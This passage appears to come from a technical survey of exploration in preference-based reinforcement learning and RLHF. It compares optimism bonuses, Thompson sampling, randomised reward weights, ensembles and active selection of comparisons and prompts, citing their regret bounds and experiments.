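Li and Yan proved that, with a probability of at least 16%, VPO loses at least half a point in every round after the first, up to round

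½ · exp(r_max/β)

where r_max is the highest reward the learner considers possible and is at least 3β. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.02, a value close to the best ones reported for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, it is about 3 × 10²¹.

Drawing the second response from the reference policy, as XPO does, would solve this problem because A would appear in a third of all questions. But Li and Yan give a second example where this method also fails. With r_max = 10, the three options are worth 0, 8 and 10, and the reference policy almost always picks the one worth 0. The learner soon tries the other two, and both beat it nearly every time. As long as neither loses, the optimistic learner gives both the maximum score of 10 and picks them equally often.

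If the reference policy picks each good option once in κ tries, this can go on for up to κ or ½ · exp(r_max) rounds, whichever is smaller. For r_max = 10, the second figure is again about 11,000. The proof guarantees a loss of only 0.01 per round, with probability 1/64, but it covers every β up to 1. At β = 0.1, a policy that splits its choices between the two good options loses about 0.93 per round.

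### Comparing each policy with the one before

Li and Yan's algorithm is still optimistic, but its calibration policy changes every round. The learner looks for rewards under which some new policy beats its current policy by as much as possible, then switches to that new policy. The rater compares a response from the new policy with one from the old, so the label is evidence about the same reward difference that made the new policy look promising.

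In the first example, a learner that has been picking B and C gets its largest possible lead by assuming that A is excellent and that B and C are worthless. So it tries A, compares it with B or C, and learns from the answer. In the second example, the old and new policies both pick good options, so half of the comparisons are between the option worth 10 and the one worth 8. The rater prefers the better option in 88% of these.

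Over T rounds, the regret of this algorithm grows at most as

κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))

multiplied by a polynomial in r_max, log T and the number of options. Here κ limits how strongly the reference policy may favour an option over one that raters clearly prefer. The exponent of T is ½ when β is zero, 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1. The influence of a poor reference policy is mild when β is small. With κ = 1,000,000 and β = 0.1, for example, κ^β is only about 4.

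The bound has no exponential factor, but for any positive β it grows faster with T than the usual √T. Li and Yan conjecture that some slowdown of this kind is inevitable once the exponential factor is removed. They have not tested the algorithm experimentally, and their theorem covers only a single prompt with a separate reward for each option. Because the bound grows with the number of options, it gives no useful limit for a language model.

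### Why a weak opponent hides large differences

The second example fails because of the flat ends of the logistic curve. If an option leads its opponent by 8 points, a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the opponent in only about 1 answer in 3,000. Comparisons with a worthless opponent therefore give almost no evidence about which of two good options is better:

| Opponent's reward | Option worth 10 wins | Option worth 8 wins |
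|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | 99.97% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 88% | 50% |

The learner would need about 9,000 comparisons between the option worth 8 and the worthless one to have a 95% chance of seeing the better option lose even once. About 13 direct comparisons between the two good options would settle their order, by the Hoeffding bound from the first section.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factors in earlier guarantees to this flatness. The usual proofs first bound the error in the predicted preference and then convert it into an error in reward:

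error in reward ≈ error in preference probability / σ′(gap)

The slope σ′ is 0.25 when the reward gap is zero and about 0.0003 when it is 8. An error of 0.0001 in the probability therefore becomes an error of 0.0004 points in the reward gap when the gap is zero, and 0.3 points when it is 8. For large gaps the slope shrinks like exp(−gap), so converting from probability to reward can multiply the error by a factor of exp(R_max), where R_max is the range of the rewards. Large gaps are common in practice, since a correct answer to a factual question should beat a wrong one almost every time.

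### Climbing in small steps

Chen and colleagues avoid the flat part of the curve with an algorithm called SE-POPO, which runs in stages, each with a fixed opponent policy. Within a stage, the learner compares its current policy with the opponent and adds a bonus for a high predicted *win rate* against it. Earlier methods gave the bonus for a high score instead. Because a win rate needs no conversion, the proof can bound the learner's shortfall in win rate without dividing by a tiny slope.

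A small shortfall in win rate means a small shortfall in reward only if the opponent is good enough. Chen and colleagues proved that if a response y is at most one point better than the opponent's response y′, then

r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y\* preferred to y′) − P(y preferred to y′)]

where y\* is the best response. The factor R_max appears because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, however much better y\* is.

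At the start, the only available opponent may be the reference policy, which can be far too weak. But a weak opponent is easy to beat, and the learner only needs to improve on it by some fixed amount. Each stage's policy then becomes the opponent for the next. In the example, the first stage produces a policy that picks the options worth 8 and 10. The two options have clearly different win rates against this opponent, so the second stage can separate them. In general, SE-POPO needs about R_max stages. The total number of samples is the sum over these stages, whereas measuring the whole gap in one step takes exponentially more samples as the gap grows.

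SE-POPO needs on the order of d · R_max⁷/ε² labels to come within ε of the best reward, where d is the number of features in the preference model. For a range of 8 points, R_max⁷ is about 2 million. XPO's bound on the shortfall contains exp(2R_max), so its label count contains the square of that, about 8 × 10¹³. Both figures come from upper bounds and leave out other factors, so their ratio does not predict savings in practice. The theorem requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, so it does not cover training with a fixed KL penalty.

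Computing the win-rate bonus exactly requires sampling new responses from the policy throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. Their practical version only lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, much as XPO does. After three rounds on Llama-3-8B-SFT, the model trained this way beat the starting model on 73.3% of held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. Lowering the probability of known responses also encourages longer ones, and this model's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's.

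Another of their experiments tests the choice of opponent more directly. They ran iterative DPO twice, once with both responses from the latest policy and once with the second response from the original model. After two rounds, both win rates were about 87%. After the third, the win rate was 91.2% with the latest policy as the opponent and 89.4% with the original model. We would expect this gap if a policy learns little from an opponent it nearly always beats.

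### A bonus built from past comparisons

GEB and SE-POPO's practical version both treat a response as familiar because some policy often produces it. DEPO, the method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), instead bases its bonus on past comparisons. It summarises each response by averaging a frozen language model's internal features over the response's words and compressing the average to 512 numbers. It then uses past comparisons to measure the uncertainty about each pair's feature difference, as Dueling RL does, and multiplies that uncertainty by a scale γ_t to get the pair's bonus b. The learner adds b to the estimated difference in reward before computing the win rate, so a response gets a higher win rate if raters have seen few similar comparisons.

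DEPO's regret bound again contains a factor exponential in the size of the reward weights, because estimating large gaps still requires dividing by the slope of the logistic curve. The paper also gives a bound of √(dT/γ) in place of d√T, where d is the number of features and γ measures how well the sampled pairs cover every direction. This bound is never smaller than d√T, because feature differences have a length of at most 1. That limits γ to at most 1/d, where the two bounds are equal.

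The experiments follow the design of Chen and colleagues, and DEPO came first:

| Method, after three rounds | Win rate on held-out prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 ± 0.7% | 36.1 ± 0.6% |
| XPO | 72.9 ± 0.6% | 38.2 ± 0.7% |
| SE-POPO | 73.2 ± 0.5% | 40.1 ± 0.7% |
| DEPO | 74.1 ± 0.5% | 41.6 ± 0.6% |

AlpacaEval 2 is a public test that uses a different judge from the one used in training. DEPO's comparisons were also more varied. The top ten directions accounted for 59% of the variation in their features, compared with 69% for DPO. On a coding test, where labels came from running the programs, DEPO solved 18.8% of medium problems, while the other methods solved 14.5% to 15.2%.

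It is less clear that the bonus caused these gains. Like SE-POPO, DEPO draws no new responses during training. It sums its bonus over past pairs instead. The policy cannot change b for a past pair, so b affects training only by changing that pair's weight. The scale γ_t keeps the typical bonus at 0.02, which changes the weight by at most 2%. The printed objective also raises the probability of the opponent's past responses, whereas the matching term in SE-POPO lowers it. This may be a misprint, but it makes the source of the improvement harder to identify.

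### Is the fault in optimism or in the formula?

Optimism can work under the penalties for which Li and colleagues found that the usual bonus backfires. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) added an explicit bonus for uncertainty about each pair to the estimated reward, and compared the current policy with the previous one. They proved that regret grows only as log T under KL, forward KL and several related penalties. Under KL, their bound grows as 1/β, while the bound for greedy sampling grows as exp(1/β). GEB's criticism therefore applies to a shortcut that replaces uncertainty with the value of the best policy and does not keep the reward's zero point fixed.

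The shortcut is popular because the explicit bonus takes a lot of computation. Every round, the learner has to search for the two reward functions that disagree most about a pair while agreeing on past data. The theorem also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, where the logistic curve is never flat. In simulations with ten options, greedy sampling again did nearly as well.

Li and Yan's first example shows that optimism about single options is not enough when feedback comes from comparisons. It gives the learner an option to try, which is sufficient if the learner observes rewards, but a preference learner also needs an option to compare it with. Dueling RL avoids this problem by choosing both policies together, based on the uncertainty of their difference. The flat ends of the logistic curve are a problem with the feedback, so they also affect learners that don't use optimism. For instance,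 PBRR without its fallback keeps comparing its policy with the same reference policy, even when that policy is so far ahead that the comparisons fall on the flat part of the curve.

The choice of opponent matters even more when preferences do not fit on a single scale. There is then no reward to be optimistic about, and a policy is good if no other policy beats it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard method for this setting, which samples only from its own evolving policy, can need exponentially many labels as β shrinks. Their fix makes the main policy more cautious by raising the probability of its own recent responses. A separate policy explores by finding opponents in parts of the game that past comparisons cover poorly.

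## How can added randomness replace a bonus?

An exploration bonus requires a search, which can be too large to carry out. Dueling RL, for example, has to find the two policies whose difference it is least certain about. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are about 9.8 million ways to assign one action to each state, and about 48 trillion pairs of such policies. A learner can avoid this search by adding noise. It can add noise to its choice of action, so that it sometimes takes an action other than the one it rates highest, or it can add noise to its estimate of the reward and then do whatever is best under the altered estimate.

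### Noise in the action

In the four-option example, the stalled learner favours s4, and comparing s4 with s2 would end the stall. If the learner compares s4 with one of the other three options at random, it takes three queries on average to reach s2. If it picks both options at random, it takes six. If it explores in only a tenth of its rounds, the averages rise to 30 and 60 rounds. These idealised figures assume that the rater answers correctly and that the learner then refits all its scores.

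Keeping the favourite in the comparison matters more when there are many options. With 1,000 options, the learner needs 999 queries on average to reach the right comparison, instead of about 500,000 with random pairs. But it still queries options that raters have rejected as often as options that nobody has tested.

A common refinement is to pick each option with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a *temperature*. A low temperature makes the learner greedy, and a high one makes it pick almost uniformly. The stalled learner scores s1 to s4 at 1.5, 1, 2 and 6. At τ = 5, it picks s4 45% of the time, s3 20%, s1 18% and s2 17%. It tries s1, which has already lost a comparison, slightly more often than s2, which has never been in one. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the scores, so a low score backed by a thousand labels has the same effect as one backed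 by none.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues tested this rule, known as Boltzmann exploration, on language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). For each prompt, the model wrote 100 responses and the rule picked two for a simulated rater to compare. It did better than any other method they tried that used a single reward estimate, and giving the two responses separate temperatures did not improve it. But their best method, which also used an estimate of uncertainty, needed far fewer labels.

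Language models also have a temperature, which applies to each word instead of the whole response. Raising it flattens the model's probabilities for the next word, so unlikely words appear more often. Some variety is necessary because a model that always picks the most likely word gives the same response twice, and comparing identical responses is useless. Asghari and colleagues therefore sampled from the five most likely tokens (words or parts of words) at each step when they collected labels, and used only the most likely one when they measured performance.

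Raising the sampling temperature adds variety without targeting what the reward model is uncertain about. Suppose a response starts with an unusual but promising approach 1% of the time, and each of its 200 words has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense. Doubling the temperature raises the chance of the unusual approach to 9%. It also raises the chance of nonsense to 3% per word, so the share of responses with no nonsense falls from 82% to 0.2%.

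Action noise is even weaker when a good result takes many steps. Suppose a robot has to move right five times in a row to reach a goal, but its current policy always moves left. If it chooses randomly between the two directions 10% of the time, it moves right 5% of the time, and a given set of five moves all go right once in 3.2 million tries.

### Noise in the belief

*Thompson sampling*, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, uses randomness instead of a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, its *posterior*, which combines its initial beliefs with the labels so far. In each round, it draws one reward function from the posterior and acts as if that function were correct. The probability that it picks an option therefore equals the posterior probability that the option is best.

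Suppose the stalled learner is certain that s4 is worth 6, and its belief about s2 is a normal distribution with a mean of 1. If the standard deviation is 5, the value drawn for s2 exceeds 6 in 16% of rounds, so the learner soon tries s2. With a standard deviation of 2, it tries s2 in 0.6% of rounds, and with a standard deviation of 1, in about one round in 3.5 million. The learner explores s2 more when it is more uncertain about s2's value, even though the mean is 1 in all three cases.

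Randomness therefore helps only if the learner's stated uncertainty is accurate. The true value of s2 is 10. If the standard deviation is 5, that is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, which is unusual but plausible. If the standard deviation is 1, it is nine standard deviations above, and the learner has practically ruled out the truth. A bonus would fail in the same way. With a bonus of two standard deviations, s2 totals 11 in the uncertain case, so the learner tries it at once. In the overconfident case it totals 3, and the learner never tries it.

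Too much uncertainty also makes the learner explore too much. If there were 1,000 untested options like s2, each with a standard deviation of 5, at least one would exceed 6 in practically every draw. The learner would hardly ever use s4 until it had tested most of the others, unless the options shared features that let it learn about many of them from one label.

A drawn reward function also stays fixed for a whole run. If that function gives the robot's distant goal a high value, the robot plans a route there and takes all five steps to the right.

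### Two draws for one comparison

A preference learner needs two options, so most methods draw twice. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, keep a separate belief about each pair of arms. If arm i has beaten arm j B_ij times and lost B_ji times, the belief about its chance of winning is a Beta(B_ij + 1, B_ji + 1) distribution, which is flat before the first duel and narrows as results come in. Each round has four steps:

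1. Compute a confidence interval for each pair, and drop any arm that cannot be among those that beat the most others.
2. Draw a winning probability for every pair, and pick the remaining arm that beats the most others in this draw.
3. Draw again for every possible opponent of that arm, with a fixed value of ½ for the arm itself. Pick the opponent with the highest draw, leaving out any that almost certainly beats the first arm.
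4. Compare the two arms and update the belief about that pair.

Suppose s4 has beaten s3 in 18 of 20 duels and has never been compared with s1 or s2. If s4 is the first arm, the algorithm picks s1 as its opponent 37.5% of the time, s2 another 37.5%, and s4 itself the remaining 25%. It picks s1 as often as s2 because it treats every pair separately and ignores the rater's earlier choice of s3 over s1. This leaves some information unused, but the algorithm also doesn't need preferences to fit on a single scale.

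The confidence intervals are necessary because random draws alone can get stuck. Wu and Liu give an example in which arm 1 beats every other arm 50.1% of the time, while arm 2 always beats every arm except arm 1. In most draws, arm 1 seems to lose to about half the others, so arm 2 beats more opponents and keeps coming first. The intervals eventually show that arm 2 loses to arm 1, and the algorithm drops it. With all the steps in place, regret grows at most as K² log T for K arms. Regret here counts how many fewer opponents the chosen arms beat than the best arm does.

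Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to behaviour over many steps. Their algorithm, DPS, also has to learn how actions affect the environment:

1. Draw a model of the environment and a reward for every combination of state and action. Compute the best policy for this draw.
2. Repeat with a fresh draw to get another policy.
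3. Run both policies and ask the rater which trajectory is better.
4. Update the beliefs about the environment and the rewards.

The rater judges whole trajectories, so the learner has to work out which steps deserve the credit. In the version with a guarantee, each label counts as y = +½ or −½, and x is the difference between the two trajectories in how often they visited each combination of state and action. The learner then draws the rewards from

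N(r̂, β² M⁻¹), where M = λI + Σ x xᵀ and r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ y x

Here β sets the scale of the noise and is unrelated to the KL penalty. M has the same form as V_t in Dueling RL, so the noise is large in exactly the directions where a bonus would be large.

In the earlier example, answers differ in politeness and detail, with estimated weights of 0.8 and −0.1. The uncertainty was 0.20 for a difference in politeness and 2.00 for a difference in detail. With a noise scale of 1, a draw favours the detailed answer 46% of the time and practically never favours a rude one. Two independent draws therefore favour different levels of detail in about half of all rounds, and the learner then compares the polite, detailed answer with the polite, brief one. Dueling RL chose the same comparison by searching through all the pairs.

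As the posterior narrows, the two draws increasingly lead to the same policy, so exploration fades without a schedule. Exploration also cannot stop too early, because Novoseller and colleagues proved that if the learner neglected some combination of state and action, its belief about that reward would stay wide, and it would eventually draw a value high enough to make it try that combination. This can take a very long time, as the example with a standard deviation of 1 shows.

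The regret bound is S√(2AT log A), for S states, A actions and T individual steps. It holds only in the limit of long runs, and it assumes that the probability of a preference rises linearly with the difference in reward. The bound is on *Bayesian regret*, which is regret averaged over problems drawn from the learner's initial beliefs, so it provides little assurance about a problem that those beliefs treat as very unlikely.

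In simulations, DPS clearly outperformed an older method that explores by taking random actions. The two methods also infer rewards differently, so exploration may not explain the whole gap. One of the tasks was RiverSwim, a chain of six states with a small reward that is easy to find in one direction and a much larger one at the other end. Most versions of DPS did better on this task when the simulated rater made some mistakes than when it made almost none. Novoseller and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum that is harder to escape when the labels have almost no noise.

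### Noise that ordinary planning can handle

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, proved a stronger guarantee, which holds for any problem in their class and for any number of rounds. They assume that rewards and the effects of actions are linear in d known features. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, repeats these steps:

1. Fit the reward weights to the labels, and add normal noise that is larger in directions with few comparisons.
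2. Work backwards from the last step of an episode, estimating the future value of each action by least squares, and add noise to these estimates too. Where an estimate is very uncertain, replace it with the highest possible value.
3. Follow the policy that is best under these noisy values, and generate one trajectory from it and one from the previous round's policy.
4. Draw pairs of reward functions from the noise distribution, and measure how much they disagree, on average, about the difference in reward between the two trajectories. Ask the rater only if this exceeds a threshold ε.

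The algorithm is practical because it adds noise to the reward weights. The noisy weights still give each step its own reward, so ordinary planning can work backwards one step at a time. An uncertainty bonus for a pair of whole trajectories does not split into rewards for single steps, so methods that use one have to search through policies.

Noise can replace optimism in the proof because the learner does not have to be optimistic in every round. The noise only needs some fixed chance, in each round, of raising the estimated value of the best policy to at least its true value. For example, a normal draw lands more than one standard deviation above its mean 16% of the time, so if the estimate is one standard deviation too low, about one draw in six makes up the difference. The proof also requires the opponent to be independent of the current round's noise, which is true of the previous policy.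 Using the previous policy also avoids comparing two almost identical trajectories from the same policy once it has become nearly deterministic.

In the example with two features, with a noise scale of 1, two drawn reward functions differ by 0.22 on average in how they score a difference in politeness and by 2.26 in how they score a difference in detail. So under the query rule with ε = 0.5, the learner asks only about detail, and it stops asking after five comparisons.

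A smaller threshold lowers regret but requires more labels. If the threshold is ε = T^(−b), with b between 0 and ½, regret grows as T^(1−b) and the number of labels as T^(2b). Ignoring constants, over 10,000 rounds, b = ¼ gives a regret of 1,000 with 100 labels, while b = ½ gives a regret of 100 with 10,000 labels. The lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues implies that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in T.

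The constants are much less favourable. The full regret bound is of the order of

εT√d + √T · d³ H^(5/2) γ + d^(17/2) H^(11/2) γ³

where H is the number of steps in an episode and γ = √(κ + B²) measures how hard it is to estimate rewards from preferences, with B as the limit on the length of the reward weights. With ten features and ten steps, the last term exceeds the middle one until T passes 10¹⁷. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose.

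For nonlinear problems, PbTS draws a reward function and a model of the environment from exact posteriors. It achieves the same trade-off in T, but only for Bayesian regret, and computing the posteriors becomes the main difficulty.

### Collecting trajectories before asking

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues removed the assumption of linear effects. Their algorithm, RPO, draws noisy reward weights and passes them to any standard reinforcement learning method, which returns a nearly optimal policy. As in PR-LSVI, the opponent is the previous policy. Its regret bound grows as √(κd³T), so it scales with d^(3/2) instead of d³.

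RPO has two settings, which differ only in where the noise is centred. To keep regret low, RPO draws weights centred on the current estimate. To find a good final policy, it draws weights centred on zero, so the learner ignores what it has learned about which behaviour is good and explores wherever it is uncertain. In the example with two features, the drawn politeness weight is then negative half of the time, so the learner gives rude answers in half of all rounds, however many labels it has.

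Asking a person after every round is slow, so a further version combines the noise with *experimental design*, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing informative measurements:

1. Fit the weights to the labels so far, and use the best policy for them as the opponent.
2. In each round, draw noisy weights, train a policy on them, and store one trajectory from it and one from the opponent, without asking for a label.
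3. Continue until the stored pairs would raise the total information by a set factor, 1 + C. The measure of information is the determinant of V_t, the matrix that records which directions the comparisons have covered.
4. Choose pairs from the store one at a time, always taking the one that raises the determinant most. Stop when the chosen pairs contain as much information as the whole store.
5. Send the chosen pairs to raters, all at once.

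In the two-feature example, the determinant is 101. Another comparison about politeness would raise it to 105, while one about detail would raise it to 505, so the algorithm picks the one about detail. The number of batches grows only as d log T. Ten features of modest size, C = 1 and 10,000 rounds would give about 100 batches. Waiting for a batch to fill raises the regret bound by a factor of only √(1 + C), or about 1.4 here.

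### When only the final policy counts

Thompson sampling was designed for low regret, and it can waste comparisons when only the final choice matters. Suppose the learner gives s4 a 95% chance of being best and s2 a 5% chance. Two independent draws will differ in only 9.5% of rounds. In the rest, the learner compares an option with itself and learns nothing.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives two rules for choosing the second response, depending on who the raters are. When the raters are users who want good answers, the learner keeps drawing until it gets a response that differs from the first. When the raters are paid, it picks the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. In tests with simulated raters on a summarisation task, the rule for users gave the best responses during learning, while the rule for paid raters improved the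 trained model faster.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, address the common case in which a learner starts with old preference labels and can collect a limited number of new ones. Their algorithm is called Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL):

1. Compute a posterior from the old labels, allowing for the rater's competence. One parameter describes how consistently the rater chooses, and another how well the rater knows the true reward.
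2. In each episode, draw two reward functions and two models of the environment, and compute the best policy for each draw.
3. Run both policies, get a label, and update the posterior.
4. After the last episode, return the best policy for the most probable reward function and environment.

During learning, PSPL works much like DPS, but its guarantee concerns *simple regret*, the shortfall of the policy it finally returns. After K episodes of H steps each, this is at most of the order of

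√(δ₂ · S²AH³ / K)

where δ₂ is the probability that a policy built from the old labels alone falls short. According to the theorem, δ₂ shrinks exponentially with the number of old labels.

That part of the result looks too strong, because the formula for δ₂ depends on the number of old labels and the rater's reliability, but not on which behaviours those labels covered. In the four-option example, a thousand old comparisons of s4 with s3 would make δ₂ tiny, although they contain no information about s2. The exponential improvement can therefore hold only if the old data covers the best behaviour. Without that improvement, the bound still shrinks as 1/√K.

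### How a neural network can represent uncertainty

All these algorithms need draws from a posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a large neural network. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a *Laplace approximation*, which fits the reward model and then treats the posterior as a normal distribution centered on the fitted parameters. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change in the parameters makes the fit much worse, and wide where it makes little difference.

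The most common approximation is an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. The learner picks one member at random as its draw from the posterior. Liu and colleagues train several small networks, called heads, on top of one frozen language model, which takes much less compute than training several language models.

A small ensemble approximates the posterior only coarsely. If the correct posterior ranks s2 first in 16% of draws, there is an 18% chance that none of ten independently drawn members ranks it first, leaving the learner stalled. If the posterior ranks s2 first in 0.6% of draws, that chance is 94%.

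The members also have to disagree about options that are missing from the labels. Christiano and colleagues made them differ by *bootstrapping*, or training each on a different random sample of the labels. This creates disagreement about options that appear in the labels, but not about s2, because leaving out some comparisons of s4 with s3 doesn't change the score for s2. If every member starts with the same score for s2, the ensemble will appear certain about the one option for which it has no evidence.

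Randomised prior functions, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer introduced in 2018 for ordinary reinforcement learning, keep the members of an ensemble disagreeing where there are no labels. Each member adds the output of a trainable network to that of a second network with fixed random parameters. Training fits the sum to the data, so the trainable part cancels the random part where there are labels, but the random part remains elsewhere. Agnihotri and colleagues use a similar approach in the practical version of PSPL. For each draw, they keep each new label with 75% probability and each old one with 60% probability, shift the initial beliefs by a random amount, and refit the model.

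An *epistemic neural network* generalises the ensemble. Its reward r(x, y | z) depends on an extra input z, the *epistemic index*, as well as on the prompt x and response y. Each value of z gives one plausible reward function, so drawing a random z is a draw from the approximate posterior. In an ensemble, z is simply the number of the member. Dwaracherla and colleagues train such a network by minimising

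λ‖θ − θ̃‖ + the average over z of the cross-entropy loss

where θ are the network's parameters and θ̃ their random initial values. The cross-entropy term makes every plausible reward function fit the labels. The other term keeps the parameters near their starting point, which preserves the initial disagreement where there are no labels.

Their best method for choosing responses was a version of double Thompson sampling. The language model writes 100 responses. The learner draws one z and takes the response with the highest reward under it, then keeps drawing new values of z until a different response has the highest reward. If this fails too many times, the learner picks the second response at random.

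These methods can only choose among the responses the language model writes. A response the model produces once in 200,000 tries will be among the 100 candidates for only about one prompt in 2,000. Liu and colleagues address this by also training the language model on artificial labels from randomly chosen members of the ensemble, so that it learns to propose responses that some members rate highly.

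*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) uses an ensemble of whole language models instead, and picks one for each prompt to write both responses. This widens the range of responses, but if one model tends to write s2 and another s4, the rater will mostly compare s2 with s2 and s4 with s4, and seldom s2 with s4, which is the comparison needed to learn which is better.

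### Choosing between a bonus and noise

Noise is easier to compute than a bonus, but the standard proofs give it a guarantee that is weaker by a factor of √d in d dimensions. For a draw to have a fixed chance of being optimistic, the noise must be about as large as the confidence set in every direction. The independent errors in these directions add up, so the draw lands about √d times as far from the estimate as the edge of the confidence set.

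| Algorithm | How it explores | Growth of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling RL | Bonus for uncertain pairs of policies | κd√T |
| RPO | Noise in the reward weights | √κ · d^(3/2) · √T |
| PR-LSVI | Noise in the reward weights and value estimates | √(κ + B²) · d³ H^(5/2) · √T |
| DPS | Draws of the rewards and the environment | S√(2AT log A), in the long run and on average over the initial beliefs |

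RPO's bound is lower than Dueling RL's whenever κ is larger than d, which is usually the case when some rewards are far apart. With ten features and reward gaps of up to 10, it is lower by a factor of about 47. This advantage comes from a tighter confidence set, not from the noise, and a method with a bonus could also use that set.

Noise is also convenient when raters label many pairs at once. If nothing changes until a batch is complete, a learner with a fixed bonus makes the same choice every time it faces the same prompt. In the four-option example, it would use all 64 labels in a batch on s2 or none of them. A Thompson sampler with a standard deviation of 5 would try s2 about ten times. A bonus can adapt within a batch if the learner updates V_t after each question, which it can do without the answers because the matrix depends only on the pairs chosen. Noise varies the questions without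 this extra step, but unlike a design that picks the pairs in a batch together, it does not prevent near-duplicate questions.

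## Which comparisons are worth paying for?

Suppose a learner has generated a thousand candidate pairs and can afford labels for fifty. Exploration bonuses and added noise help bring unfamiliar responses into the pool, but the learner still has to rank the pairs for labeling, and some may be better left unlabeled.

### Close calls and real disagreements

The simplest ranking is by *predicted closeness*, where the learner asks about the pairs for which its reward model gives a preference probability nearest to 50%. This requires only one reward model, but it does not separate rater noise from epistemic uncertainty.

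With an ensemble of reward models, the learner can instead compute the *variance* of the members' predicted probabilities, as Christiano and colleagues did. Or it can compute the *expected information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce the uncertainty about which member is right. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) gives a convenient form of this quantity, which *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies to a single comparison:

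information gain = H(average p) − average of H(p)

Here p is one member's probability that the rater picks the first option, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of that prediction. Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the member is certain.

In the following examples, half of the ensemble makes one prediction and half makes another:

| Predictions of the two halves | Average | Variance | Information gain |
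|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 10% and 90% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| 35% and 65% | 50% | 0.0225 | 0.07 bits |
| 0% and 20% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 bits |

Ranking the pairs by predicted closeness puts the first three in a tie and the fourth last. But the ensemble members agree about the first pair, so a label on it cannot favour one member over another. On the second pair, half the ensemble must be badly wrong, and if the rater gives the more likely answer, a single label raises the odds in favour of the correct half to nine to one.

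Variance and information gain rank the last two pairs differently. Whichever option the rater picks on the third pair, the odds between the halves shift only to 65:35. On the fourth pair, the rater will probably pick the option that both halves predict, but the other answer would rule out half of the ensemble.

*BatchBALD* (2019) explains that information gain is high when an ensemble's average prediction is uncertain but each member's prediction is confident. The best comparison to ask about is therefore one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the rater can give reliably.

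Variance and information gain both depend on the predicted choice rather than the score, so they give little weight to pairs on the flat ends of the logistic curve. There, ensemble members can disagree about the score gap by several points and still predict almost the same choice.

*Experimental design*, which RPO uses to fill its batches, needs no ensemble. It favours pairs whose feature differences lie in directions that earlier comparisons covered little. The simplest form counts every past comparison equally. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each one by the slope of the logistic curve at the estimated gap between the two responses. A comparison between equally good responses then has a weight of 0.25 and one with a gap of 6 points has a weight of 0.0025, so it takes about a hundred comparisons with a 6-point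 gap to match one between equals.

Retraining a large model after every label would take too long, so learners usually request labels in batches. A common shortcut, according to *BatchBALD*, is to choose the questions with the highest individual scores, which counts overlapping information more than once. Suppose half the ensemble predicts 10% for a pair and the other half predicts 90%. If a learner asks about that pair twice, the scores add up to 1.06 bits, but finding out which half is right provides only 1 bit, and the second label adds just 0.21 bits. Asking about two nearly identical pairs wastes labels in the same way.

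A question can score high on an accurate measure of information and still be useless. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that learning about a model's parameters need not improve the predictions that matter, because the usual formula ignores which inputs the model will receive. In reward learning, the 10% and 90% pair might consist of two responses so bad that no sensible policy would give either. Its 0.53 bits would then be useless, while the 35% and 65% pair might contain the two best candidates.

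Dueling RL avoids this by first dropping policies that cannot be best. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* describes a looser method. The learner picks one response by Thompson sampling, then chooses its rival using a weighted average of the variance of the predicted choice and the rival's predicted chance of winning. With 1,400 labels from a simulated rater, equal weights did best. With 3,500 labels, ignoring the variance did best, though that result comes from a single run.

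### Choosing the prompt

Most RLHF projects pick prompts at random from a pool. Choosing them deliberately is another way to save labels, and *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for doing so. The method keeps an upper and a lower estimate of how often each response would beat a random response to the same prompt. It then selects the prompt with the largest difference between the highest upper estimate and the highest lower estimate, and requests a label for it.

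For example, suppose prompt 1 has one response with a win rate between 85% and 90% and another with a win rate between 20% and 70%. The second range is wide, but the second response cannot be best because its upper bound is below the first's lower bound. The difference between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound is only 5 points. On prompt 2, the two ranges are 60% to 80% and 50% to 75%. The difference is 20 points, so the learner picks prompt 2.

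The method then compares the response with the highest upper estimate with a random one. If rewards are linear in d features, the final policy's shortfall on its worst prompt shrinks as d log T/√T after T labels. Das and colleagues object that a random opponent wastes labels because it nearly always loses. Mehta and colleagues adapted their method for language models partly for this reason, since a random string of tokens is easy to tell from a real sentence.

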